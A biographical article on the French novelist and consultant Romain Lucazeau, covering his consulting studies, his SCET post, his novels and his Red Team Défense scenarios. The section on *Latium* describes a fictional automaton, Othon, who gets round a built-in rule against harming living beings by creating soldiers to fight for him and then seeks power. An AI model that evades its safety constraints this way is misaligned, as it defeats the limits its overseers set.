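# Romain Lucazeau: career, science fiction and work for the French armed forces

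## From philosophy to consulting and the head of a public company

Romain Lucazeau is a French novelist and strategy consultant who trained in philosophy. In June 2021 he became chief executive of SCET, a consulting subsidiary of the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts. He wrote *Latium* (2016), a novel about intelligent machines that have outlived humanity, and took part in Red Team Défense, a programme in which authors and artists imagined future threats for the French Ministry of the Armed Forces.

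### Philosophy, teaching and a business degree

Lucazeau studied at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in rue d'Ulm, Paris, a small and very selective state school that trains researchers and teachers. Students traditionally enter through a competitive examination, for which they prepare for two or three years after secondary school. He also passed the agrégation in philosophy, a competitive state examination used to recruit teachers in France. The state fixes the number of posts each year, a jury ranks the candidates, and only the highest-ranked pass. Those who pass remain agrégés for life, whatever work they do next.

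Lucazeau's known teaching was in higher education, although most agrégés in philosophy teach in secondary schools. According to the biographical note in Albin Michel's announcement of his later novel *La Nuit du faune* (2021), he taught at Paris-IV Sorbonne, then the capital's main university for the humanities, and at Sciences Po, the Paris school of political and social science, before he became a consultant. He was 39 in June 2021, so this was probably in the 2000s. He also took an MBA at the Collège des Ingénieurs, a management school that usually admits young engineers and scientists.

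### Consulting for public bodies

He began his consulting career at Monitor Group, an American strategy firm co-founded by the Harvard economist Michael Porter. He then moved to the Paris office of Roland Berger, a German firm, where he rose to partner in the public-sector team. According to the Caisse des Dépôts' *Nominations à la Banque des Territoires* (2021), his clients were the French state, public agencies, local authorities and social landlords. He advised them on long-range forecasting, policy design, the reorganisation of public services and local economic development.

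Consultants rarely publish what they write for clients, so the best evidence of Lucazeau's work is three studies that Roland Berger published under his and his colleagues' names. They list him as a project manager in October 2015 and as a senior project manager in May 2016 and January 2017. He became a partner some time between then and June 2021.

Roland Berger's *Pour un vrai choix stratégique d’investissement public dans les territoires* (2015) is the boldest of the three. The government was then cutting the number of mainland regions from 22 to 13 and giving the largest cities wider powers. Lucazeau and his co-authors found the reform useful but thought it did little about the economic problem. Local authorities spent €221 billion a year, of which €58 billion was investment, about two thirds of all public investment in France. They spread this investment thinly, partly to help weaker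 places keep up. Meanwhile, jobs were concentrating in a few cities. Toulouse, Bordeaux, Nantes and Montpellier accounted for 57% of the job gains in areas where employment grew between the end of 2008 and the end of 2012.

The case for changing course starts from how growth spreads. A car factory buys parts from many suppliers, so in a manufacturing economy money put into one place reaches others. In an economy of services and research, more of the value stays where people design things, and firms benefit from being close together because they can more easily share equipment, find the skills they need and form partnerships. Economists call such a concentration of related firms a cluster. France had only three of the thirty largest in Europe, and only the aircraft industry around Toulouse was highly specialised. Social spending came to 32% of French GDP and public investment to less than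 3%. Because pensions, benefits and other social spending already did most of the redistribution between regions, the paper argued that there was little reason to use investment for it too.

They set out three courses for the years 2015 to 2025, with an estimate of yearly growth for each:

| Scenario | Where public investment goes | Paris and 5 to 7 other large cities | Outlying areas | France | Added GDP by 2025 |
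|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | Spread across the country, as before | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% | €134 billion |
| Balance | The 20 largest urban areas | 2.3% | 0.2% | 1.0% | €227 billion |
| Polarisation | Paris and 5 to 7 other large cities | 4.1% | 0.0% | 1.7% | €376 billion |

The authors preferred polarisation, which they called rather iconoclastic. They acknowledged that outlying areas would stagnate and lose people, industrial jobs would keep disappearing, and much of the new work would be low-skilled personal services. But faster growth would bring in more tax, which could pay for more social transfers, and each big city would take on new obligations towards its hinterland.

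Roland Berger's argument about the direction of policy may well be right, but its estimate of the gain from polarisation is weak. It put the gain at 1.1 points of growth a year, the difference between the 1.7% and the 0.6% in the table. Elsewhere, the study assumes growth of 1% to 1.5% in the dispersion scenario and puts the current trend at 1.0% to 1.2%. Against that trend, the gain is about 0.6 points, roughly half the stated figure. Nearly all of it depends on a handful of cities doubling their recent growth rate and keeping it there for ten years. The study lists policies that this would require, mainly housing and transport to relieve congestion, but never shows where the 4.1% comes from.

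It is hard to say how much of this is Lucazeau's own view, because four consultants signed the study and he was the most junior.

The second study, Roland Berger's *Logement social* (2016), covered a sector he would deal with again at SCET. It examined the finances of France's social landlords, who let 4.8 million homes and took in about €22 billion a year in rent. Public subsidies covered about 15% of the cost of a typical new social home, and public loans through the Caisse des Dépôts covered about 75%. Landlords had to find the remaining 10% or so themselves.

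A landlord uses its rent to pay for management, upkeep and loan repayments, which make up 40% to 50% of its costs. The rest of the rent goes first to renovating old buildings and then to the landlord's own share of the cost of new ones. Building subsidies had fallen from €706 million in 2010 to about €250 million in 2015, so each new home needed more of the landlord's own money. The average cost of building a home had nearly doubled since 2000, to about €141,000, and renovation needs were also rising. In the firm's model, landlords would gradually run out of money for new construction between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changed.

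Lucazeau and his colleagues offered ten remedies, nearly all of which a landlord could adopt without waiting for the state. They included building where demand is high and the landlord already has many homes, pooling purchasing and back-office work, putting rent payments and repair requests online, and managing debt and property more closely. This is standard consultants' advice, and a sceptic would notice that a consultancy was telling landlords to buy the sort of help it sells. But the diagnosis rests on falling subsidies and rising costs, and doesn't depend on the remedies.

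He turned to adult training in Roland Berger's *Formation professionnelle et Eductech* (2017). France spent about €770 a year on it per person of working age, against €560 in Germany, but the money went mostly to people who needed it least. Some 56% of engineers and managers received training, compared with about 35% of manual and clerical workers, and job seekers got only 14% of the spending. The study also sorted fifteen technologies by maturity. Online courses were already widespread, while software that adapts a course to each learner's results was still in development, with the hope that it would reduce dropout. The study placed teaching by artificial intelligence at the earliest stage, along with virtual and augmented reality, and warned that such tools were expensive and suited people already at ease with computers. This was a fair assessment of the market in early 2017, but it quickly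 became dated.

He also worked with the Institut de l'entreprise, according to the Fédération des Epl's *Romain Lucazeau nommé directeur général de la SCET* (2021), which gives no dates or projects. The institute, a think tank founded in 1975, has more than 120 members, many of them large companies, and is funded entirely by private money. It regularly covers public finance and government reform, among other subjects. Its *Dépense publique*, which a working group under its honorary president Michel Pébereau wrote for the 2017 presidential campaign, called for an immediate and lasting cut in public spending. By 2021, Lucazeau had spent years advising the state from private firms and a business-funded institute.

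### SCET and the Caisse des Dépôts

His next employer is part of the Banque des Territoires, one of the five business lines of the Caisse des Dépôts. The Caisse des Dépôts is a French public financial institution that invests in housing, local development and strategic companies, and its holdings include the post office and the public investment bank Bpifrance. It set up the Banque des Territoires in 2018 to give local authorities and social housing bodies a single point of contact for advice and financing. The Banque des Territoires also serves local public companies and the legal professions, and works through 16 regional directorates.

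SCET is an advisory company. It is legally a subsidiary of the Caisse des Dépôts but is managed as part of the Banque des Territoires, which also lends and invests. A town that wants to rebuild a run-down district might borrow from the Banque des Territoires and hire SCET to help plan the work.

Many of SCET's clients are local public companies (*entreprises publiques locales*, or Epl), which local authorities set up and control to build neighbourhoods, run buses or manage housing. In 2021 the Fédération des Epl, their national association, counted 250 of them in SCET's professional network and said the network was more than sixty years old. The federation and SCET jointly train these companies' staff. By 2021, SCET had three subsidiaries, Aatiko, CEI and Citadia.

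Olivier Sichel, who ran the Banque des Territoires and was deputy head of the group, appointed Lucazeau chief executive (*directeur général*) of SCET, effective 2 June 2021. The post brought a seat on the executive committee of the Banque des Territoires. Lucazeau's predecessor, Stéphane Keïta, had both chaired and run SCET since February 2015. Sichel split the two roles and gave the chair to Carole Abbey, who oversaw the group's strategic shareholdings. Two independent directors joined the board at the same time: Dominique Bussereau, a former minister who led the council of the Charente-Maritime department, and Michel Grass, a regional banker who had built up a group of private clinics.

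The change came with a new strategic plan. In the Caisse des Dépôts release, Sichel asked Lucazeau to strengthen both the early advice SCET gives to shape projects and its practical help with carrying them out, for local authorities, local public companies, social landlords and others with local projects. SCET was also to keep supporting its existing network. This reads as continuity, since Sichel credited Keïta with consolidating the company and asked Lucazeau to take the same development further. Sichel set no public targets for revenue, staff or number of projects, so it is hard to judge Lucazeau against the brief.

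His role at SCET clearly fits his earlier work on social housing, but it fits less easily with his work on regional policy. The 2015 study he had signed urged the state to stop spreading investment for the sake of equality between places and to concentrate it on Paris and five to seven other cities. He now sat on the executive committee of the Banque des Territoires, which described its purpose as serving every kind of area, from the countryside to the big cities, and fighting the divides between them. The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because the study would have kept redistribution through social transfers, and SCET sells expertise and does not decide where France invests. Even so, he was now working for many of the places that would have lost investment under the study's proposal.

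The release fixes his position as of 10 June 2021. It is no guide to whether he still ran SCET in 2026.

### Whether he is a civil servant

Lucazeau is sometimes called a civil servant, which is understandable given his education. In France, a civil servant (*fonctionnaire*) holds a permanent rank in a public corps, usually after passing a competitive examination. Many people who work for the state or for companies it owns are not civil servants.

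Lucazeau was very probably a trainee civil servant for a few years at the ENS. The official biography of 2021 calls him an *ancien élève*, and *élèves* is the school's name for students who enter through its main competitive examination, who are trainee civil servants and draw a salary while they study. That status ends with the course. The agrégation gives access to a corps of state teachers, but a new agrégé must also complete a probationary period before the state grants tenure. A tenured teacher can then take long unpaid leave to work elsewhere and keep the rank, so Lucazeau could have remained a civil servant on paper through his years in consulting. Nothing in the published biographies shows that he did, or that he ever got tenure.

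His job at SCET doesn't make him a civil servant either. SCET is a *société anonyme*, an ordinary joint-stock company with a board of directors, and its staff work under private employment law even though its parent is public. Civil servants do run such companies. Keïta, for example, graduated from the ENA, the school that then trained senior officials. He served in the finance inspectorate and became a prefect, the state's representative in a department, before working at the Caisse des Dépôts.

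The best evidence that Lucazeau had not held a government post is the comparison with Keïta, whose biography the Caisse des Dépôts printed in the same release as his. Keïta's lists each of his prefectures and ministerial offices, while Lucazeau's mentions no ministry, prefecture or inspectorate, only Monitor Group and Roland Berger. A public institution introducing a new executive would be unlikely to omit a government post. "Public-sector executive" is accurate from June 2021. Before that he was a private consultant with public clients, and "civil servant" fits, at most, his student years and a teaching rank he may or may not have held.

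## Essays, Latium and La Nuit du faune

Lucazeau wrote fiction and criticism alongside his consulting work. His first novel, *Latium*, came out in 2016, the same year as the housing study he signed at Roland Berger. It is about 950 pages long, in two volumes.

### Essays and short stories

Author Wars' online bibliography, *Romain Lucazeau*, lists seven essays and five short stories but dates only two of them, an opinion piece from 2020 and the story "De si tendres adieux" from 2016. Two other essays can be no older than the novels they discuss. "Marx, le sexe et les robots" discusses Philippe Curval's *Lothar Blues* (2008), and another essay is a reading of Chris Moriarty's *Spin State* (2003).

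Judging by their titles, most of the essays use popular science fiction to discuss philosophy, Lucazeau's own subject. One is about rationality in *Star Trek* and *Battlestar Galactica*, and its title puns on faster-than-light travel and the Enlightenment (*les Lumières*). Another is about the political philosophy of "herbertisme", presumably a reference to Frank Herbert, who wrote *Dune*.

"Comme un capitaine en son navire" is subtitled "Descartes watching Goldorak on television". Descartes wrote in his *Meditations* (1641) that the mind is not in the body as a pilot is in a ship, because a person feels a wound, whereas a pilot only sees a hole in the hull. *Goldorak*, a Japanese cartoon hugely popular with French children from 1978, is about a giant robot with a pilot inside, which is the arrangement Descartes ruled out for human beings. In *Latium*, the minds have become ships, so there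 is no separate pilot.

"Y a-t-il un monde à l'intérieur ?" ("Is there a world inside?") deals with what its subtitle calls the computer model of personal identity. In the usual version of this model, a person is to a brain what a program is to the machine that runs it. Someone remains the same person because their memories and dispositions continue, whatever happens to the underlying matter. The best-known difficulty is copying. If a machine ran two copies of one person, each would have the same claim to be the original, yet they would be two people. Another question, which the main title may refer to, is whether a program that handles information about the world has any experience of it.

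The problem in Lucazeau's essay comes up again in *Latium*, whose heroine returns to life after thousands of years and has to work out what she now is.

The undated stories are "La dernière fête avant l'oubli", "La troisième dimension", "Le vieux jardinier des pierres" and "Quatre étoiles au firmament". "De si tendres adieux" was nominated in the short-fiction category of the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire, a French jury prize for science fiction and fantasy, but did not reach the final list.

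### Latium: machines without their makers

Denoël published both volumes of the space opera *Latium* in its science-fiction series Lunes d'encre. In the far future, a catastrophe called the Hécatombe has killed off humanity, and its intelligent machines, or automata, have turned themselves into immense starships. The catalogue summary from the French armed forces' libraries (Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense) describes them as lonely and neurotic because they have lost the beings who were both their makers and their gods.

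The automata have modelled their society on Rome. Their capital is the Urbs, Latin for "the City", and their territory, Latium, is named after the region around ancient Rome. Raphel's master's thesis at the University of La Réunion, *Une tentative d'un retour à un « âge d'or »* (2022), describes ships so large that they hold exact copies of oceans, forests and other places that human beings loved. The common people of the Urbs are called the Plebs. In the second volume, the heroine, Plautine, sees them and feels both curiosity and disgust. Some are tiny and others gigantic. They have dozens of legs, or wheels, or tentacles, and a few have patches of skin between metal plates.

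An alien race is about to invade. The automata have the firepower to stop it, but their programming contains a rule, the Carcan, that forbids them to harm living beings. (A *carcan* was the iron collar that held a convict to the pillory.) The rule protects the invaders too, although they aren't human and mean to take what humanity left behind. The automata therefore wait in the Urbs for an attack they regard as inevitable.

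The rule still holds after the death of the automata's makers because it is part of how the automata work and never depended on enforcement. Their makers' death probably made the rule harder to remove, since the people with the best claim to change it were gone. The automata also revere humanity, which gives them a second reason to keep its law.

Human beings gave the automata a purpose and a limit, and the Hécatombe destroyed the purpose. When Plautine wakes at the start of the first volume, she remembers that the universe no longer contains any meaning, value or anything that could count as a command. She has nobody left to serve, but the old prohibition still binds her. This seems to be the main cause of the automata's misery, more than grief or the coming war.

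### Othon's soldiers and Plautine's hope

Othon, an ambitious proconsul (the Roman title for a provincial governor), has found a way round the rule. In exile on a distant planet, he has created a race of dog-men, primitive warriors whom the summary compares to Homer's, and he plans to use them as auxiliaries. They are living creatures with no programming, so nothing forbids them to kill the invaders, and Othon can prepare a war without fighting himself.

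The trick works only if the rule covers what an automaton does itself and not what it arranges for others to do, which is a serious gap in a safeguard. Othon also stands to gain a great deal of power at home, as the one prince with an army where nobody else can fight. Plenty of Roman generals took the throne with troops they had raised for the frontier. He has also put himself in humanity's old position by making a species to serve him. By late in the second volume, the rule no longer keeps him out of the fighting. In a scene that Raphel quotes, he uses a devastating weapon himself during a barbarian attack, then watches ships collide and fall burning onto a planet.

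Plautine, once his ally, has drifted for centuries at the edge of Latium. She is the last automaton to hold what the summary calls a mystical hope that humanity will return. Then she detects a signal and recognises it as the trace of a very old event she can't clearly remember. It may come from living humans, and she sets out to find them.

Othon wants the automata to survive without their makers, and he needs soldiers for that. Plautine wants to find the makers, so that the automata would again have someone to serve, who could perhaps release them from the rule. Neither plan is obviously foolish, but hers depends on a faint signal after thousands of years of silence, and his gives power to the least scrupulous person available. They can't choose separately, because her quest turns out to be tied to his war.

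The search takes Plautine to the planet Lepsis and the site of a city from her earlier life, where she finds lines in the sand and a few low mounds. She realizes that millennia separate her first life from her resurrection, and concludes that her self has a dimension of time and is therefore mortal. This answers the puzzle about identity and copying. Plautine decides that she has an age, unlike a pattern of information, and that what happened while she was gone is part of who she is.

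Lepsis also changes how Plautine sees the Hécatombe, which the publisher's summary calls a mysterious affliction. Standing on the empty plain, she lists words for what is missing, ending with "murder", and Raphel confirms that one of the characters caused the catastrophe. The name was a clue from the start, since a hecatomb was originally a Greek sacrifice of a hundred oxen, which someone had to carry out.

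### Corneille, Asimov and Leibniz

*Latium*'s clearest literary debt is to *Othon*, a tragedy by Pierre Corneille first performed in 1664. The play is set in Rome in the year 69, when the old emperor Galba has to name an heir. Othon loves Plautine, the daughter of the consul Vinius. Vinius fears that their rivals will destroy them all unless Othon becomes emperor, so he tells Othon to court Galba's niece Camille instead, and Plautine also urges Othon to give her up. Galba chooses another heir, but the soldiers revolt and kill Galba, and Othon takes the throne. Vinius dies in the upheaval.

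As Raphel points out, Lucazeau took the names Othon and Plautine from Corneille's play, and Corneille took his plot from the Roman historian Tacitus. Lucazeau borrowed at least one more name, Camille, for a character who works in a ruined palace on an organism that would wipe out and replace every form of life it meets. Othon's companion Plutarque shares his name with Plutarch, the Greek biographer who wrote a life of the historical Otho.

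Lucazeau seems to have kept the central conflict as well as the names. Corneille's lovers have to decide how much they will give up for power and safety. In the novel, Othon is still the ambitious one, and Plautine still puts another loyalty before him, although it is now to an extinct species.

The Carcan comes from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which first appeared in full in a 1942 story. The first law forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, letting one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either. Asimov then wrote many stories in which robots obey the laws and things still go wrong.

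Lucazeau's rule differs from Asimov's first law in two ways. It has to be broader, because Asimov's law protects only human beings and would have left the automata free to fire on aliens. It also has to be narrower about indirect harm, forbidding only Othon's own acts. Asimov's law also forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction, so if it covered all living things, Othon could hardly raise an army to inflict harm, and his scheme would fail at once.

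The influence of the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz is harder to establish. Leibniz held that reality consists of monads, simple mind-like substances. A monad has no windows, in his phrase, so nothing passes in or out, yet each one mirrors the whole universe from its own point of view. A solitary mind with a copy of the world inside its hull closely resembles a monad, and Lucazeau had the training to intend the resemblance. But his ships send signals, make alliances and ram each other, which monads cannot do. Leibniz's theory therefore helps describe the automata's loneliness but does little to explain the plot.

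The publisher's summary compares Lucazeau to the science-fiction writers Dan Simmons and Iain M. Banks. The comparison is promotional but justified. Raphel notes that Simmons had already combined robots, space battles and Greek antiquity in *Ilium* and *Olympos*, and Banks's novels have machines with nearly godlike powers. Raphel traces the gigantic ships to Glen Cook's *The Dragon Never Sleeps* (1988).

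### Prizes and readings

*Latium* won the 2017 Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire for a novel in French. Locus' *Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire 2017 Winners* (2017) lists the other finalists as Christophe Carpentier, Laurent Kloetzer, Vincent Message and Olivier Paquet. The novelist Joëlle Wintrebert presided over the ten-member jury, according to File 770 (2017), an American science-fiction news site. The jury announced its choices on 24 May and gave out the prizes on 4 June at the Étonnants Voyageurs festival in Saint-Malo.

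According to the *Latium (Tome 1)* page on Nextory, an e-book service, the book also won two awards for newcomers: the "revelation" prize of the Futuriales, a French festival, and the European Science Fiction Society's Chrysalis Award.

*Latium* did less well with the wider community of readers. In July 2017 it was one of eight finalists for the Prix Rosny aîné, which members of the French national science-fiction convention decide by vote. Kloetzer's and Paquet's novels were also finalists, and François Rouiller's *Métaquine* won (File 770, 2017). One lost vote doesn't prove much, but a jury may have more patience than convention members with a very long novel full of Latin and Greek.

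The prose also requires patience. On Lepsis, Plautine looks at an empty plain and finds in it a gap, a wound, a lack, discontinuity, negativity and finally murder. Some readers will find this grand, and others will find the list too long. The battle scenes are more concrete. In one, two ships collide, their stores of antimatter explode, and burning debris sets off a chain reaction through the rest of the fleet.

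Raphel's thesis is the fullest academic study of *Latium* so far. When she wrote it, in 2021–22, she found only reviews by journalists and amateurs, and no university criticism. She compares the novel with René Barjavel's *La Nuit des temps* (1968) and two films, *High Life* and *Ad Astra*. She argues that in all four, characters in a ruined world try to return to a golden age, and do so in closed places such as ships, where they can control everything. For the automata in *Latium*, the golden age is the time when humans were alive. The novel itself makes a similar return by modelling its far future on Greek and Roman antiquity.

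This explains the borrowed antiquity in *Latium*, which might otherwise look like decoration. Machines that have lost their makers would plausibly cling to the makers' oldest stories, and Raphel reads the borrowing as resistance to the catastrophe. She also observes that Plautine, who gazes at ruins, is one herself, damaged and out of date but able to show what once existed.

Some of Raphel's close readings are less convincing. One passage describes a series of explosions as a maelstrom, and she links that single word to the sea monsters of Norwegian folklore and then to Othon as a monster of the stars, but writers use "maelstrom" for any violent confusion. She also avoids politics, because she sets out to study form and objects to critics who want science fiction to be useful for understanding the real world. That choice is defensible but awkward when the subject is Lucazeau, who was by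 then also writing scenarios for the armed forces. It leaves plenty to say about the Carcan as a political problem.

### La Nuit du faune

Lucazeau's second novel, *La Nuit du faune*, is much shorter than *Latium*, at 256 pages. Albin Michel published it in September 2021, three months after Lucazeau took over at SCET, in the series Albin Michel Imaginaire. Gilles Dumay, who founded the series, had run Lunes d'encre when *Latium* came out.

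Astrée looks like a little girl but is an ancient creature with enormous powers, the last of a vanished people. She lives on a mountaintop with only silent old machines for company. One afternoon a faun disturbs her. He wants glory and knowledge, and above all to learn what will become of his primitive race. Astrée has nothing left to learn. She has explained the cosmos so thoroughly through science that it has lost its depth and poetry, and she is deeply bored. At nightfall they leave the solar system for the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way and then travel further, meeting other civilisations and forms of life.

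Albin Michel presents the book as a philosophical tale about the impermanence of civilisations. The genre goes back to Voltaire, whose *Micromégas* (1752) sends a giant from a planet of Sirius and a companion from Saturn to visit the Earth. The theme also has a French precedent in the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote after the First World War that civilisations now knew they were mortal. Lucazeau extends Valéry's idea from Europe to a whole galaxy.

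The fate of Astrée's people largely answers the faun's question. They knew nearly everything and still disappeared, so knowledge alone won't save his people. At best, the journey can show him whether anyone has done better, or whether a civilisation is worth having even if it is bound to end.

Her name fits this idea, since Ovid's Astraea is the last of the immortals to leave the Earth after the golden age has given way to violence. Raphel's argument about lost golden ages might suit this book even better than *Latium*, because Astrée can remember hers and doesn't seem to want it back. In *Latium*, by contrast, Plautine is in the same position and crosses space because of one signal.

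The novel was nominated for the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire, according to Author Wars, but did not win. By the time it appeared, translators were working on Russian and Chinese editions of *Latium*. A third novel, *Vallée du carnage*, followed in 2024.

### Politics and AI in his own name

In *Latium*, a rule meant to keep machines safe leaves them helpless, but this is not Lucazeau's verdict on real AI. Othon, who acts on the view that the rule leaves machines helpless, stands to gain an army by doing so, while Plautine faces the same predicament and looks for human beings instead. Neither character speaks for Lucazeau. His listed essays discuss machines in fiction and the computer as a model of the mind, but make no statement about real AI systems.

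He directly addressed politics within the science-fiction world in his 2020 opinion piece, "Tribune #utogate: Politique et littérature dans le champ de la science-fiction". A *tribune* in the French press is a signed article in which the writer takes a public position. The hashtag probably refers to a dispute over the Utopiales, the science-fiction festival in Nantes, but the title alone doesn't show which side he took.

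## Writing future wars for Red Team Défense

After *Latium* made his name and before *La Nuit du faune*, Lucazeau joined the Ministry of the Armed Forces' Red Team Défense, a group of about ten whose scenarios were set between 2030 and 2060. He already knew long-range forecasting from his consulting work, but the ministry wanted stories from people with no military experience.

### Why the ministry turned to fiction

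Weapons take so long to develop, and stay in service for so long, that planners have to think about wars half a century away. Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), in *La Red Team Défense*, give the example of a nuclear missile submarine, which takes more than twenty years to develop and then serves for about thirty. A submarine that engineers began to plan in 2022 would therefore still be in service in the 2070s. All three writers helped to run the programme, so this is the organisers' argument for it.

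The ministry already had plenty of people studying the future, but the organisers complained that many forecasting methods rely heavily on past events and that forecasters stay close to what they already know. Fayet and Férey (2023) add, in *Imaginer au-delà de l’imaginaire*, a paper for the think tank Ifri, that most officers have had much the same training. Superiors' ratings also determine officers' promotion, so voicing criticism can harm their careers, a risk novelists don't face.

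The writers started from something that planners regarded as unthinkable and worked out the consequences, without having to say what was likely. The story still had to be plausible, or officers would spend their time arguing about whether it could happen. Florence Parly, then the minister, told the writers to surprise the armed forces and explore paths that the forces had not seen or did not want to see.

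The name "Red Team" is slightly misleading. Fayet and Férey explain that in American usage, a red cell plays the enemy, while a red team tests its own side's plans and habits of thought. The French programme used the term more loosely, for science fiction about future wars, and some critics found this confusing. Its creators replied that people question their assumptions more readily when fiction makes them imagine themselves in a situation.

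### The founding date and the members

The ministry decided on the programme in summer 2019. Fayet and Férey give 2019 in their main text but 2018 in their summary. The agency that ran the programme, the Defence Innovation Agency (Agence de l'innovation de défense, AID), dates from 2018. Emmanuel Chiva, then its director, told a parliamentary hearing in October 2021 that the agency dated from September 2018 and that the decision on the Red Team came the following summer, according to the minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Mission d'information de la conférence des présidents sur la résilience nationale* (2021). Writers could apply until 15 February 2020, according to Theatrum Belli's *Lancement de l’appel public à la concurrence*, and the team presented its first work that December.

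Chiva counted 1,200 replies, about 600 of them usable. The Connexion's *Sci-fi writers help French army imagine wars of future* reports that ten members were chosen from more than 600 applicants, a figure that probably counts only the usable replies. Besides Lucazeau, the publicly named members included the space opera author Laurent Genefort, the crime writer DOA, the novelist Xavier Mauméjean and Virginie Tournay, a political scientist who also writes novels. Xavier Dorison and François Schuiten came from comics, and Jeanne Bregeon was a designer. Others stayed anonymous, some because they feared criticism for working so closely with the defence establishment.

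The agency ran the programme with the armed forces' general staff, the procurement agency (Direction générale de l'armement, DGA) and the ministry's directorate for international relations and strategy. Université PSL, the Paris university that includes Lucazeau's old school, the ENS, won the contract to recruit and coordinate the team. The writers formed the Red Team, ministry staff the Blue Team and academic experts the Purple Team. A Black Team coordinated the project, and a White Team served as a scientific advisory committee.

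Chiva told the hearing that the Blue Team's job was to steer the writers towards useful subjects and keep them in touch with reality, not to control or censor them. The difference between steering and controlling is small, especially since the Blue Team's own institutions chose the themes.

### From a theme to a finished scenario

For each season, the Red Team proposed four themes, and the armed forces, the DGA and the strategy directorate picked two. For the first season, they chose "massive asymmetry" and "a world of decoys".

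Lucazeau does not seem to have published an account of what came next. The best substitute is an interview with his colleague Tournay, *J’ai voulu pointer des contradictions morales en faisant parler les corps* (Tournay and Chaudet, 2025). She says the writers began with "what if" questions, such as what would happen if all digital infrastructure collapsed, or if everyone could change how they perceived reality. They brainstormed, sketched worlds and rough plots, tried these out on soldiers and revised them.

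Université PSL found experts to answer practical questions. For a story about a nation of floating towns, the writers consulted specialists in the history of piracy, small nuclear reactors and fish farming to work out how the inhabitants would get food and power. The ministry also took the writers to military units. Tournay thought these visits essential because a story, unlike a report, has to convey what soldiers feel and how much their bodies can take. Designers then turned parts of each scenario into videos, illustrations and 3D objects.

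Tournay says a cycle lasts about six months, but Université PSL's *Red Team Defense announces Season 2 scenarios* describes the second season as more than a year's work. She may be counting only the writing.

The Blue Team then prepared the military response with the general staff and the DGA's planners. It worked back from the threat in 2060 to the equipment due around 2030, and considered which studies or projects to start now.

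Some of the writing was secret from the start, and only members with security clearance worked on it. The minister could release a secret scenario once the team had presented it. The military's answers stayed secret even when the story was public. At the hearing, a member of parliament asked what one published scenario had led to, and Chiva replied that he couldn't say.

### "Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold"

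The scenario he had asked about came from the first season, which the team presented in July 2021, a month after Lucazeau took over at SCET. Université PSL's *Red Team Defense* lists him among the eight people who conceived the season's two public scenarios.

By 2040, nine in ten Europeans belong to a "safe sphere", a virtual community whose members see the world through augmented reality that matches their beliefs and interests. Neighbours may no longer see the same street. In Big City, the government is losing its authority as the population splits up. After a once-in-a-century flood ravages the city, the threat of a bioterrorist attack throws it into chaos in 2045. Rival spheres spread garbled information and try to destroy people's reputations.

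The European Union orders an evacuation, and French forces go in. They have little reliable information about conditions on the ground, and many of the people they are there to save distrust them. At home, crowds protest against bringing back civilians who may be infected. The team also created a soldier's testimony after the mission. Dead bodies had piled up in her field of vision alongside advertisements for a holiday paradise.

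The first phase ends fairly quickly. The soldiers then help the previous authorities "secure the real world" by reducing the spheres' influence over local people. Disabling the most virulent spheres takes several years.

This is a well-chosen military problem, because an evacuation works only if people believe the same warning, and better weapons won't make them believe it. The ending is much weaker. PSL's synopsis doesn't explain how an army would disable a safe sphere, or answer the story's hardest political question, which is who would decide which spheres were virulent.

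The season's other scenario, "The Sublime Porte Reopens", is about missiles so fast that each side hides behind a "hyperfortress", a network of sensors and defences that the other can't break. A nationalist junta in Troy threatens the neighbouring Ionians and Thracians, whom Carthage arms. The war drags on through sabotage, spying and cyberattacks until a crude nuclear weapon explodes in the atmosphere and Carthage intervenes.

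There is no evidence that Lucazeau came up with the Trojans and Carthaginians, though readers of *Latium* will naturally suspect it. The team wrote collectively, and PSL credits all eight people with both scenarios. The ancient names also had a diplomatic use, because the public scenarios never named a real adversary. Turkey is easy to recognize here, however, since the Sublime Porte was the Ottoman government and the site of Troy is in Turkey.

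His part in the later seasons is less clear. Chiva said the agency was free to change writers between seasons, and PSL's announcements of the second and third seasons don't list the writers.

### The other seasons and the books

The organisers numbered the seasons from zero to three, which is why some documents count four seasons and others call the third the last. Université PSL's *A Final Season for Red Team Defense* describes the closing pair of public scenarios. Seasons zero, two and three produced six in all:

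| Season | Scenario | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P-Nation | Climate refugees and people who refuse compulsory microchips form a floating pirate nation that raids the land for resources |
| 0 | Barbary Pirates 3.0 | Well-funded pirates hide their identities behind deepfakes |
| 2 | After the Carbon Night | Soldiers must rescue scientists from a jungle under strict limits on energy use |
| 2 | An Ecosystem War | Genetic interventions go wrong and turn nature into spreading, deadly green zones |
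| 3 | The Space Rush | Competition for resources on the Moon and asteroids leads to sabotage and then open conflict |
| 3 | Facing the Hydra | Brain implants give civilians instant military skills, so an enemy can keep replacing its soldiers |

Artificial intelligence has a small role in these stories. It produces the pirates' false faces, and Chiva linked "Chronicle" to AI's ability to show a reality that doesn't exist. He told the hearing that such manipulation worried him more than high-intensity war. The Hydra's implants connect human minds, which remain in charge. None of the eight public synopses has a machine pursuing its own aims, though the secret scenarios may. The absence is a little surprising, because the team included the author of *Latium* and the ministry had listed AI among its main themes in 2019.

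Éditions des Équateurs published the first volume of *Ces guerres qui nous attendent* ("The wars that await us") in 2022 and the second in 2023. Together they contain the six public scenarios from seasons zero to two. The Ministère des Armées (2022) promoted the first volume at the Paris book festival, alongside an air force history and a wounded soldier's memoir, and listed the hacking of brain implants among the volume's subjects. The book became a bestseller, according to *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* (Sangar, 2025).

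### Effects on military planning

The strongest public evidence that Red Team Défense had an effect is a single study. Chiva told parliament that his agency was funding it in 2021 to respond to a threat in one of the secret scenarios. He did not disclose the study's subject or cost.

He also remarked that the Covid-19 pandemic had resembled one of the team's scenarios. The resemblance doesn't show foresight, because writers were still applying in February 2020, when the virus was already spreading. Chiva cited a better forecast, the report *Chocs futurs* from the government's defence and security secretariat, which had anticipated that kind of crisis fairly well.

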